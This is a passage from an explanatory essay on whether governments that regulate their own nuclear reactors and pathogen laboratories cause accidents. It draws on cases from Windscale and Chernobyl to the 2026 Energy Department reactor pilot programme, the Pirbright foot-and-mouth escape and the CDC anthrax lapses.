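The UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the reactors and answered to no safety inspectorate. The inquiry was also internal, led by William Penney, who directed Britain's bomb development and sat on the authority's board. Like the review of Gold King that EPA paid for, its report was more candid than its lack of independence would suggest. Penney's team found too few instruments, no proper written instructions for the warming procedure, and a confused division of responsibility. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, who was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, kept the report secret. The government published a shorter account that emphasized the staff's errors of judgment, and released Penney's report in 1988.

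Penney found those faults in less than two weeks, and an outside inspector could have found them just as easily before the ninth warming. So Windscale is a fairly strong example of an exemption that helped to cause an accident, though an imperfect one, because the government was pressing the plant for hydrogen-bomb materials and an inspector could not have made an air-cooled graphite reactor safe. In 1959 Parliament created a licensing system for commercial reactors but exempted the authority's own.

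### Castle Bravo

A regulator could not have prevented the mistake that made the Castle Bravo test so destructive. The hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 yielded 15 megatons, but its designers had expected about six. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, it broke apart in the explosion and supplied extra tritium for the fusion reaction. The designers were the world's leading experts, and the subject was so secret that any outside reviewer would have had to rely on them.

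In 1946 the US Navy moved the inhabitants of Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles to the east, before tests of far smaller bombs. It did not move them in 1954. The night before the explosion, weather officers reported that some of the winds were turning towards Rongelap, but the commanders went ahead. White ash fell on the island for hours, and children played in it. The navy evacuated the islanders after about two days. By then they had received nearly half of a dose of radiation that would kill most people, and many had burns and were losing their hair. Most of the small children later developed thyroid growths. The ash also fell on American weathermen, on the more distant atoll of Utirik, and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

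Ten days later, the AEC announced that a "routine atomic test" had unexpectedly exposed some people to radiation. It said there were no burns and everyone was well. It let the Rongelap people return in 1957 to their still-contaminated island, and its doctors studied them for decades. The islanders left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the assurances.

A joint task force of the AEC and the military both ran the test and decided whether it was safe to proceed. Someone with no stake in the schedule could have insisted on moving a few hundred people or waiting for a better wind, either of which would have delayed the test by days. The bomb would still have been two and a half times as powerful as expected, but far fewer people would have been exposed to the fallout.

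### Hanford and Rocky Flats

Hanford's worst known release was deliberate. In December 1949, the plant dissolved fuel that had been out of the reactor for only about sixteen days and still contained large amounts of short-lived radioactive iodine. Roughly 8,000 curies of the iodine went out of the stack, apparently so that the government could learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Nobody warned the farms and towns downwind, and the public learned of it from documents that the Energy Department released in 1986. With an external regulator, the AEC would have had to ask for permission. It might well have obtained a national security exemption, but an official would have had to approve it in writing.

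The Rocky Flats plant, sixteen miles from Denver, shaped plutonium into the cores of bombs. Plutonium shavings can catch fire on their own in air, so workers handled them inside sealed glove boxes. In September 1957 some scraps ignited in a box made partly of plastic, and the fire spread to the exhaust filters that kept plutonium out of the air. The AEC told the people of Denver very little. In May 1969 another plutonium fire broke out, spread through tons of combustible shielding, and came close to breaching the roof. Firefighters had to use water, although water can help plutonium start a chain reaction.

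After the second fire an outside chemist, Edward Martell, took his own soil samples and found plutonium beyond the fence. Most of it had come from drums of waste oil that had been leaking outdoors for years. Workers were in much greater danger than neighbours. A study for Colorado's health department later judged the added cancer risk to neighbours small, though some residents and researchers still dispute this.

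Two similar fires twelve years apart in the same plant are better evidence against self-regulation than a single disaster of any size, because the AEC had investigated the first fire and knew what had burned. An ordinary fire inspector could object to tons of flammable shielding around a metal that ignites by itself without any secret knowledge.

Outside authorities eventually intervened. The Energy Department maintained for years that the federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a court in Tennessee rejected that view in 1984. In June 1989 FBI and EPA agents got into the Rocky Flats plant by arranging a meeting about a supposed terrorist threat, then raided it. The plant stopped making bomb cores that year and never resumed. Rockwell, the company that ran it, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged nobody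 at the department, which had supervised Rockwell and paid it performance bonuses.

### A safety test at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986 began during a test of a safety feature. If the power station lost its outside electricity, its diesel generators would take up to a minute to start powering the cooling pumps. Engineers hoped the turbine could power the pumps in the meantime as it slowed down. Three earlier tests had failed, so it was reasonable to run another.

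The electricity grid's controller delayed the test by about nine hours, so a night shift that had not prepared for it had to run it. Power dropped almost to zero. To raise it again, the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods, which left the reactor unstable and still at less than a third of the planned power. They ran the test anyway, with the emergency cooling switched off. When they pressed the shutdown button, the rods went in together, and their graphite tips briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. The reactor exploded within seconds.

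The accident released about 140 million curies, not counting inert gases, which was seven times the total at Mayak. Two workers died that night and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands of people who were children in the region at the time later developed thyroid cancer, and most of them survived. Projections of all eventual deaths start at about 4,000 and go much higher. The authorities did not evacuate the neighbouring town of Pripyat for a day and a half, and they announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

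A more important secret was the effect of the graphite tips, which Soviet engineers had noticed in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania. The operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. The Soviet Union had by then set up a state inspectorate for nuclear power, formally separate from the ministry that ran the station, but it had little power over the designers. When experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their account in 1992, they moved much of the blame from the operators to the design and this weak oversight. An inspectorate with access to the Lithuanian results and the power to shut reactors down until the rods were changed would very probably have prevented the explosion. One that only approved test plans might have allowed the Chernobyl test, because the plant treated it as an electrical exercise.

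Strong external regulation has failed too. In March 1979, about half of the core melted in a privately owned, NRC-licensed reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the signs. A similar failure had occurred at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the NRC had not alerted other owners. The Three Mile Island reactor had a containment building, which held nearly all the radioactivity, and people living nearby received a tiny dose on average. After Chernobyl, the Energy Department reviewed Hanford's N Reactor, shut it down in January 1987 for safety improvements, and never restarted it.

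### The exemption reaches private companies

The Energy Department kept the power to regulate its own reactors (Brumfiel, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, NPR, 2026). For decades this covered only a handful of reactors, which the department used on government land for research and weapons work. According to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026), President Trump signed Executive Order 14301 in May 2025, directing the department to create a Reactor Pilot Program for companies with new designs. The goal was for three reactors to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose eleven projects from ten companies, and some of the projects are on private land.

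An exemption that Congress wrote for the government's own plants therefore now covers companies developing commercial products. The department offered them approval without an NRC licence but no money, and many of them wanted the approval more. "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier," Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told company heads in June 2025.

The department relies for its legal authority on the 1954 act, which lets it approve reactors for research, development and demonstration, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). The exception Congress made in 1974 is an obvious difficulty, because it put new reactors meant to demonstrate commercial suitability under the NRC. Research and commercial demonstration are hard to separate here. Deep Fission plans to lower a reactor down a mile-deep borehole in Kansas and later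 sell power from the same unit under an NRC licence, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, accuses the president of creating the programme to get round the NRC's stricter rules.

The department's position resembles the AEC's after 1954. It writes the safety rules and reviews the designs, and it must also meet a presidential deadline. Brumfiel found that about thirty of its experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC do the reviews. Each company also has a "Concierge Team" that reports directly to the secretary of energy and works to speed up its application. No evidence has emerged that a team overruled a reviewer, but reviewers who want more time know that the team can report the delay to the secretary.

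### The rewritten orders

The department governs its reactors partly through federal regulations, which it can't change without public notice, and partly through internal "orders", which it can change without telling the public. In the autumn and winter of 2025 its officials rewrote more than a dozen orders for the pilot programme and gave them to the companies. The public did not know about the new versions until NPR obtained copies and reported on them on 28 January 2026.

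The rewriting removed over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, by NPR's count. Seven security directives totaling more than 500 pages became one of 23 pages, which dropped the limits on guards' working hours and the detailed rules for emergency drills. The old order on radiation prohibited most radioactive discharges into public sewers, and the new one says operators should avoid them. The new rules no longer require a designated engineer responsible for understanding each critical safety system. They also raise the dose to a worker that triggers an official accident investigation.

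The most contested cut was the ALARA principle, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", which requires operators to keep radiation doses below the legal limit whenever they reasonably can. Without it, a company can use less concrete shielding and let staff work longer shifts near the reactor. Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved its removal in a January 2026 memo, to reduce costs and to match what he called the available scientific evidence. Drafts of the new orders had already omitted it in August 2025.

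There are reasonable arguments for the department's changes, despite its secrecy. Kathryn Huff, who ran its nuclear energy office under President Biden, told Brumfiel that operators often apply ALARA beyond what is reasonable and that the principle should be re-examined. The length of the rules is also a poor measure of safety. The department told NPR that the rules it cut were unnecessary and that it has kept its safety standards, and companies must still produce preliminary and final safety analyses, as they would for the NRC. World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) reports that the department carried out a readiness review before Oklo, a California company, could load fuel into its test reactor. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer at a company outside the programme, argues that the industry will learn more from building small reactors than from talking about them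 for another forty years.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of the industry, told Brumfiel that the department was "taking a wrecking ball" to the system that had prevented another Three Mile Island. Some narrower objections are harder to answer. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump dismissed him in 2025, pointed out that detailed rules told contractors how to comply, so shorter ones may not save time. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer now in private practice, worries that a company will rely on the softer wording on sewers and break the Clean Water Act, which has not changed. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, could not see why anyone would drop the requirement to use the best available technology to protect water supplies. Huff, despite her doubts about ALARA, called the changes a clear loosening that she would have wanted the public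 to discuss.

The department has almost no defence for the secrecy. It had already given the orders to ten companies, so military secrets can't have been the reason. It said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort", but NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers and no draft markings. The department has since put the orders on a public website, and told NPR this in reply to a freedom-of-information request. When it wanted to relax some worker-safety rules for the same programme, it had to publish the plan, because those rules were regulations rather than orders.

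In February 2026, the department further reduced outside scrutiny by excluding advanced reactors from the usual environmental reviews. It based the decision on federal agencies' experience, current technology and accepted industry practice, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

### Five reactors and a short record

The programme beat its deadline. Antares started its Mark-0 at Idaho National Laboratory in early June 2026, in what the Department of Energy called a "zero-power" test, where the chain reaction sustains itself but makes hardly any heat. Valar's Ward 250 followed in Utah on 18 June. It also began at zero power, according to the Department of Energy (2026), but NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reported that by the end of the month it was producing tens of kilowatts of heat inside a tentlike structure in the desert. Deployable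 Energy's Unity was the third to start, at the turn of the month, and Aalo's test reactor was the fourth, early on 4 July. Oklo's Groves reactor, near Lockhart in Texas, had started by 6 August, and in November the department cleared it for unrestricted operation.

World Nuclear News' reports on the five reactors mention no accident, injury or release. This is weak evidence that the new rules are safe, because the reactors have run for a few months at most and have done little that could hurt anyone outside the site. The dangerous products of fission build up with power and time. A large power station makes about three million kilowatts of heat, so a reactor that makes a few tens of kilowatts for a summer holds a tiny fraction of the fission products that were inside the Chernobyl reactor. The new orders also reduced record-keeping and raised the dose that triggers an investigation, so a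 minor accident in 2026 is less likely to be officially recorded than one in 2024.

Small reactors can still kill the people who work on them. On 3 January 1961, three men were reassembling the controls of SL-1, a small army reactor at the AEC's testing station in Idaho, when one of them lifted the central control rod too far by hand. Power surged for a few thousandths of a second, driving the water in the vessel upwards with enough force to kill all three. Nobody knows why he lifted the rod so far, but the rods had been sticking for some time, which is the sort of deterioration a designated engineer for each safety system is supposed to notice. The AEC was responsible for the safety of SL-1. The testing station is now Idaho National Laboratory, where Antares started its reactor.

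### Credit from the independent regulator

The NRC still decides whether a company may build a commercial version of any of these designs. But under an agreement that the two agencies published in November 2025, it defers to the department's testing and authorisation, according to *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (Camacho, 2025). The article also reports warnings from scientists and former regulators that this could endanger public health. Guidance issued in January 2026 gives NRC staff about as much authority over the department's safety reviews as Colorado's geologists had at Gold King. *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026) reports that they can observe the reviews, ask questions and submit comments.

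In April 2026 the NRC proposed a rule to give applicants credit for earlier approvals by the Energy Department or the Pentagon. Thirteen environmental and anti-nuclear groups objected in Beyond Nuclear and NIRS's *Comments Regarding NRC Proposed Rule* (2026). They argued that the rule would lower the safety standard for reactors with those approvals, that the NRC had barely explained it, and that it conflicted with the 1974 act, which had separated regulation from promotion. Beyond Nuclear wants to phase out nuclear power, so its opposition was predictable, but its motives don't affect whether the rule conflicts with the 1974 act.

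The NRC received 136 comments and finished the rule in October. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and must identify differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said good applications of this kind would make reviews more efficient.

Much of this is sensible. A measurement of how a core behaves is valid whichever agency approved the experiment, and the NRC would be foolish to ignore it. The department's judgment that a design is safe is a different kind of evidence, because the department made it under a deadline and under rules it had just relaxed. A zero-power test also provides almost no information about what happens after a full-power reactor shuts down, when the fuel keeps producing heat that must be removed. Failure to remove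 that heat melted the core at Three Mile Island.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, could allow either kind of credit. It requires applicants to explain how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations, which gives a sceptical reviewer grounds to ask for the missing tests. But it also cites a second executive order from May 2025, under which the NRC should review only new risks, not those the department has already addressed. If reviewers follow that instruction closely, a mistake in the department's analysis could carry over into a commercial licence without anyone outside the department having checked it.

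## Which accidents began in governments' own biological laboratories?

An escaped virus usually goes unnoticed until a person or an animal falls ill days or weeks later, whereas instruments can detect a radioactive leak hundreds of miles away. Investigators often can't prove how the virus got out, so it is harder than in the nuclear cases to say what a stricter regulator would have prevented. The escape with the fullest public record happened in the summer of 2007 at Pirbright, in southern England, where a government reference laboratory shared a site with a vaccine company.

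### Through the drains at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease gives cattle, sheep and pigs painful blisters. It rarely kills adult animals and is almost no threat to people, but it spreads so fast that other countries stop buying meat and livestock from any country that has it.

On 3 August 2007, tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey. The samples had gone to the Institute for Animal Health at Pirbright, a few kilometres away, which is a world reference laboratory for the disease. By the next day its scientists had identified the strain, and Pirbright was the only place in Britain known to hold it (Anderson, 2008, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*).

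The government asked Brian Spratt, a biologist at Imperial College London, to investigate. Spratt (2007) reported in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* that both main organisations on the site had been using the strain that July. The institute had small amounts for experiments, while Merial, the vaccine company, had grown 12,000 litres. The virus from the farms differed from Merial's stock at five points in its genetic sequence and from the institute's at six, too small a difference to show which was the source. Merial was the more likely source because it had handled far more of the virus.

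Merial grew the virus in two batches and centrifuged each one to remove dead cell debris. It then treated the debris with citric acid and released it into the drain. The acid works well on clear liquids, but nobody had tested it on this semi-solid waste. Merial's site director thought perhaps a tenth of the virus stayed in the debris. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99 percent of that virus, about a billion infectious units would have gone down the drain. About half of cattle that breathe in a dozen or so units become infected.

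Merial and the ministry that licensed it, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), knew that virus might survive the acid. The waste was supposed to run through sealed pipes to a treatment plant on the institute's land, which held it in caustic soda for 24 hours before releasing it to the sewer. The pipes were therefore part of the containment. Most of them were clay, and the site's engineers believed some were 50 years old. After the outbreak, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, commissioned a survey that found misaligned joints, tree roots, corrosion and leaky manholes.

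The pipes had probably leaked for months or years without infecting any animals, but two things were different that July. Exceptionally heavy rain around the 20th may have lifted contaminated water towards the surface, and builders working on new laboratories were driving heavy vehicles over the unrestricted ground above the pipes. Cameras recorded about 1,000 vehicle movements on and off the institute's site during the period when the first farm must have been infected. Spratt thought it most likely that a vehicle had carried the virus out on its wheels, but he had no direct evidence and warned that the cause might never be established.

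The government declared the outbreak over on 8 September. Four days later tests confirmed another case, and by the end of the month the disease had reached eight farms and smallholdings. The outbreak cost more than £100 million, according to early estimates. A much larger epidemic in 2001, which did not come from a laboratory, had cost about £8 billion.

A second accident is further evidence that the drains were at fault. In November 2007 a faulty valve at Merial again released live virus into the drains. By then, Anderson reports, the minister had made repairs to the drains a condition of Merial's new licence, and the repaired pipes contained the leak. The comparison isn't perfect, because the site wasn't flooded that November, but it suggests that the same repairs a few years earlier would probably have prevented the outbreak.

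### Who should pay for the pipes?

People at Pirbright had been discussing those repairs since at least 2003. A public research council owned the site and leased it to the institute, which it also funded. The institute sublet part of the site to Merial and charged it by the cubic metre for waste treatment. The worst stretch of pipe lay on the institute's land but carried Merial's waste, so the council, the institute and Merial could each argue that somebody else should pay.

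In letters that Spratt read, the three of them and Defra disagreed about the cost, the specification and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility. Their plans kept changing because the government had agreed in 2005 to rebuild the site for £121 million. The new laboratories were not due until about 2012, and the virus was going through the old pipes in the meantime, but nobody wanted to spend money, understandably, on a drain that the rebuilding might make redundant. In *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (GAO, 2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, identified the dispute over a key pipe as a possible cause.

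The institute's biological safety officer did not know that Merial expected live virus in its waste. Merial's site director did know, but he was also the company's lead safety officer, so he was responsible both for meeting production targets and for deciding whether production was safe.

Other well-funded laboratories have neglected buried infrastructure. In June 2007, according to GAO, lightning strikes knocked out both main and backup power at a new biosafety level 4 building in Atlanta owned by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency. Construction workers next door had cut a buried grounding cable some time earlier, and nobody had noticed. The CDC had not yet moved any pathogens into the building.

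### The ministry as customer and inspector

Any hazardous activity involves five jobs, and Defra did four of them at Pirbright. It wrote the rules for animal pathogens, inspected the laboratories, funded about 65 percent of the institute's work there and used the results. Others did the fifth job, operating the laboratories. Defra's chief vet also sat on the institute's governing body, though in a personal capacity. Defra could not easily shut the institute down, because it would need the institute's help in the next outbreak.

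Bill Callaghan, who had just finished eight years as chairman of the commission overseeing HSE, led a review of these arrangements, published as *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan 2007). He found no reason to question the officials' integrity, but he had many doubts about the system. One senior vet inspected all ten sets of premises licensed for the most dangerous animal diseases. Inspectors had little time for training and mostly learned on the job. Defra spent about £100,000 a year on inspections and licences, while HSE spent £1.5 million on its unit for human pathogens and genetically modified organisms, although HSE had several hundred more laboratories to cover.

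In 2004 Merial asked Defra to comment on a plan to replace part of the drains. The official who answered said it was "outwith my competence" to comment on the specification. That August, Defra also told Merial that it regarded the treated waste as potentially contaminated until it had been through the institute's plant. Defra therefore knew that the pipes might contain live virus and that Merial wanted to replace some of them. Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator with the right expertise would at least have checked that the drains were working and considered taking action.

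Defra's powers were also badly designed. Its inspectors could recommend withdrawing a licence, which would have closed the country's foot-and-mouth laboratory, but they had no milder penalty. When Defra became worried about safety at the institute, it issued licences for less than the usual five years. Prosecution was up to local trading standards officers, who mostly deal with things like short measures and counterfeit goods. Callaghan knew of no case in which they had prosecuted a laboratory for breaking its licence.

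Defra denied that its regulation had caused the escape, and told Parliament that the site's managers were responsible for containing the virus. But the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* found that the regulator's failings appeared to have contributed. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator is supposed to catch problems that managers miss.

Pirbright is a case of weak enforcement, but not clearly one of a safety exemption for the state, because Defra was just as lenient with Merial, a private company. The independent HSE also inspected the site, but mainly for dangers to staff, and this virus endangered cattle. Defra was a customer of the institute, but it is less certain how far this conflict of interest explains its failure. A ministry without that conflict might still have relied on a single overworked vet with little knowledge of drainage.

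### What the reviews changed

Callaghan recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspect laboratories that handle animal pathogens and enforce the rules there. His choice of HSE was perhaps predictable given his previous job, but Spratt had suggested the same thing. The government accepted the recommendation, and HSE took over both roles on 28 April 2008.

Callaghan wanted a single set of rules for human and animal pathogens by the end of 2008. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* explains that this proved impossible because the existing rules rested on two different Acts and the Scottish and Welsh governments had their own powers. Another body now did the inspections, but Defra, the institute's biggest customer, issued the licences until 2015 and so decided for another seven years whether the institute could hold the virus.

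### The American lapses of 2014 and 2015

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify anthrax bacteria. To make samples safe for colleagues in less protected laboratories, its staff treated them with a chemical that doesn't reliably kill anthrax spores. They saw no growth after 24 hours and sent the samples on. Somebody then noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had stayed in the incubator for about a week. CDC first said about 75 staff might have been exposed and later raised the number to 84. Many took antibiotics, and nobody fell ill. Agriculture department inspectors found that the laboratory had used expired disinfectant and carried anthrax in Ziploc bags.

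The influenza accident happened earlier that year but came to light afterwards. A CDC scientist contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1, a strain that kills most chickens and has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. CDC then shipped the mixture to an agriculture department laboratory, where the chickens died unexpectedly. The scientist had spent 51 minutes on work that should have taken at least an hour and a half, and had probably handled both strains without cleaning up properly in between. Both laboratories had strong containment, and nobody outside it was exposed. The poultry researchers told their CDC colleagues in May, but CDC's leaders heard only in July. The agency's director then temporarily closed the influenza laboratory and the one that had mishandled anthrax.

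On 1 July 2014, a scientist clearing out a cold-storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The room belonged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and was on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. By international agreement, only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and one laboratory in Russia are supposed to keep smallpox. At least two of the vials contained live virus, but they were intact and there was no sign that anyone had been exposed. The failure was that nobody had made a complete inventory for decades. Outside inspectors would have had trouble finding vials that the FDA didn't know it had, though they might have insisted on a search of the storerooms.

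The army's mistake went on for much longer. Dugway Proving Ground, in Utah, grew anthrax, irradiated it to kill it, and supplied the supposedly dead spores to other laboratories for testing detectors. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found that its sample was alive. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) records that Dugway had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over 12 years. The radiation had not killed every spore, and Dugway had tested only a small part of each batch for live ones. When the Pentagon tested 33 of the batches still in stock, 17 contained live spores. No good count exists of how many people handled the samples. As a precaution, 31 people took antibiotics, and there were no known infections.

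In both anthrax cases, the laboratory declared the bacteria dead without adequate proof. Private laboratories can make similar mistakes. GAO describes one that repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a Department of Homeland Security training centre from 2011 onwards. Ordinary error therefore explains a good deal, but an error that lasts for 12 years also raises a question about the inspectors.

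### Inspectors with laboratories of their own

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could do severe harm to people, animals or crops. Congress laid the foundations in 1996 after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and greatly expanded the programme after somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001. Laboratories that hold select agents must register, let the FBI vet their staff and accept inspections. In December 2016, 276 laboratories were registered.

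Two agencies run the programme. CDC, part of the health department, regulates agents that threaten people. An inspection service in the agriculture department regulates agents that threaten animals or plants. The two share responsibility for agents that do both, such as anthrax. Each agency also owns laboratories that the programme regulates.

GAO concluded in 2017 that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversees. The finding concerned how the programme was organised, and GAO did not claim to have caught an inspector protecting a colleague. Both agencies had already taken some precautions. In 2003 CDC moved its inspectors into an office that had no registered laboratories, and by 2017 the head of the agriculture department's inspectors could communicate directly with the head of the agency. The arrangement also has advantages, because inspectors can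 ask nearby scientists about unfamiliar techniques.

The main remedy was to have each agency lead inspections of the other's laboratories. A 2012 agreement put an agriculture department inspector in charge whenever the programme visited a CDC laboratory, and in March 2015 the agencies agreed that CDC would lead at laboratories owned by the agriculture department. Later that year, agriculture department inspectors still led at least three inspections of their own department's laboratories. They told GAO that they had overlooked the change. After the audit, the agencies adopted a written procedure in December 2017 and began checking before and after each visit that the right agency was in charge, according to GAO's later record of its recommendations. GAO has marked all of those recommendations as implemented.

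The new procedure is narrower than the promise that the inspectors forgot, because it covers the inspection service's own laboratories but not the agriculture department's others. One of the three inspections in 2015 was at a laboratory owned by the department's research service, and the department could presumably still lead an inspection there today. CDC likewise leads inspections of the health department's other laboratories, including the FDA's, and sees no conflict in this.

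Swapping inspections also doesn't give an agency expertise it lacks. In 2017 the agriculture department had 11 inspectors, while CDC had 51 inspector posts, seven of them vacant. CDC staff still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew more about human diseases than the agriculture department's inspectors, some of whom told GAO that they depended on the CDC staff. Agencies that inspect each other may also be too lenient, though there is no evidence that these two have been.

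The inspectors who oversaw Dugway worked for the health department, not the army, and they still missed the problem, which suggests that independence alone is not enough. One reason is that the rules covered only live agents. Once Dugway had declared its spores dead, they were no longer regulated, so the exclusion depended on the test that had failed. This exclusion applied to any laboratory, public or private.

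Congress had created the programme to stop terrorists, so its inspectors spent much of their time guarding against theft by counting vials and matching records. They even checked that a "Rob" in one document was the "Robert" in another. No laboratory had reported a theft since 2003, but accidents kept happening. Officials told GAO that the laboratories, not the programme, were responsible for verifying that their procedures worked. New rules in January 2017 finally required laboratories to validate their methods for killing select agents.

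Officials favoured government laboratories most clearly in the penalties after accidents. The law lets the programme's parent departments fine a laboratory up to $500,000 for each violation, and it expressly covers federal agencies. By the time of GAO's audit, no federal laboratory had ever paid such a fine. The health department's inspector general had decided not to impose any, citing the usual objection that they would only move public money around, and believing that other measures worked better. Officials had therefore created, in practice, a safety exemption that Congress had declined to write into the law.

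In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M, a state university, caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university did not report it. CDC's routine inspectors missed the infection, and it emerged only when a campaign group asked for the records. CDC suspended the university's select agent research, and in 2008 the university paid $1 million. By contrast, GAO found that the select agent programme did not refer the health department's own laboratories to the inspector general for two incidents in 2014 in which they failed to kill pathogens properly, though it had referred other laboratories for such failures. The programme has since written down when it should refer a laboratory for punishment.

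Only one of the ten suspensions or withdrawals of registration between 2003 and 2016 involved a federal laboratory. That may reflect leniency, or federal laboratories may have committed fewer serious violations. These ten cases don't show how often public and private laboratories break the rules.

Fear of a fine probably would not have prevented any of the four American lapses. The scientists did not know that the samples were dangerous, and in the anthrax cases they were the people most at risk. Better rules for killing pathogens, and inspectors who asked to see proof, would have been much more likely to prevent the lapses.

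### Sverdlovsk, Beijing and Plum Island

The deadliest of these accidents happened in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. On 2 April 1979, a military plant released a plume of anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died in the following weeks. No reliable count exists of how many people inhaled the spores. The best-known account of the cause comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States. He said that a worker had removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but nobody recorded the removal in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek was not there, so his account is second-hand.

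Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later mapped where the victims had been on 2 April, the probable day of the release, and found that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military microbiology facility. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

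A missing filter is an ordinary maintenance error, but the plant was exempt from outside control. The army supervised its own safety, and the plant's work broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had ratified in 1975 and which provided for no inspections. An outside inspector would have had good reason to insist on an alarm or a lock that stopped the machinery when a filter was missing, but, as at Mayak, no inspector was likely to get in. Secrecy also made the aftermath worse, because local doctors had to work out for themselves what they were treating.

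Researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of China's centre for disease control, made almost the same error that CDC would make a decade later. They treated samples of the SARS virus to kill it, then moved them from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one without checking that the treatment had worked. In March and April 2004, a postgraduate student and another researcher fell ill. The student travelled home by train while infected, and her mother, who nursed her, died. There were nine cases in all, and the authorities isolated or monitored hundreds of their contacts.

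The virus had escaped from laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan in the previous eight months, so the danger was well known. The health ministry was responsible both for the institute and for enforcing laboratory safety. The investigation blamed lax management at the institute, but self-regulation and weak enforcement both seem to have played a part. The government disciplined five officials, including the head of the disease-control centre, and issued national rules on laboratory safety that November. Officials were held more personally accountable than after the American or British accidents, though officials under pressure to find culprits may learn less about causes.

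Plum Island, off the coast of New York, was the US agriculture department's equivalent of Pirbright. In September 1978, cattle in its outdoor pens were found to have foot-and-mouth disease. Investigators suspected badly maintained air filters, faulty airflow around an incinerator and water seeping past a construction barrier, but did not establish which was to blame. Staff killed the animals in the pens, and the virus never reached the mainland. No people were at risk. Weak oversight is a plausible cause, because the department both ran the laboratory and supervised its safety. But the department had also chosen to work with the virus on an island, which contained the outbreak when the other precautions failed. Pirbright had no similar protection because it was surrounded by farmland.

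### A university's smallpox

Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, caught it in Birmingham, England, a few weeks before the Plum Island escape. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham and worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She fell ill in August 1978 and died a month later. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. The authorities traced and quarantined several hundred people. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself.

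An official inquiry found that staff had handled the virus outside safety cabinets and concluded that it had probably travelled up a service duct. The laboratory was due to close at the end of the year, and Bedson had been hurrying to finish his research. Experts from the World Health Organization had criticised its facilities that May, but a government advisory group had let the work continue.

The university had public funding, but it was not a government department and had no immunity. HSE prosecuted it under the same workplace-safety law that applied to any employer. The magistrates acquitted the university in 1979, after its defence cast doubt on the theory about the duct. Bad practice and weak oversight caused a fatal accident even though the university had no exemption and could be prosecuted.

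A more important difference between Birmingham and Pirbright than that power seems to have been who regulated them. After Parker's death, HSE began to oversee laboratories that worked with human diseases, and by 2007 it had 15 specialist inspectors for them. The agriculture ministry, and later Defra, kept control of work on animal diseases for another thirty years.

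## Does research meant to protect against pathogens add more risk than it removes?

Apart from the weapons plant at Sverdlovsk, most of the laboratories in these accidents were doing work meant to protect against pathogens. Intact drains and stricter inspectors make such work safer, but they don't settle whether it is worth doing, and that decision is usually made by an agency that wants the results.

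### What the treaty allows

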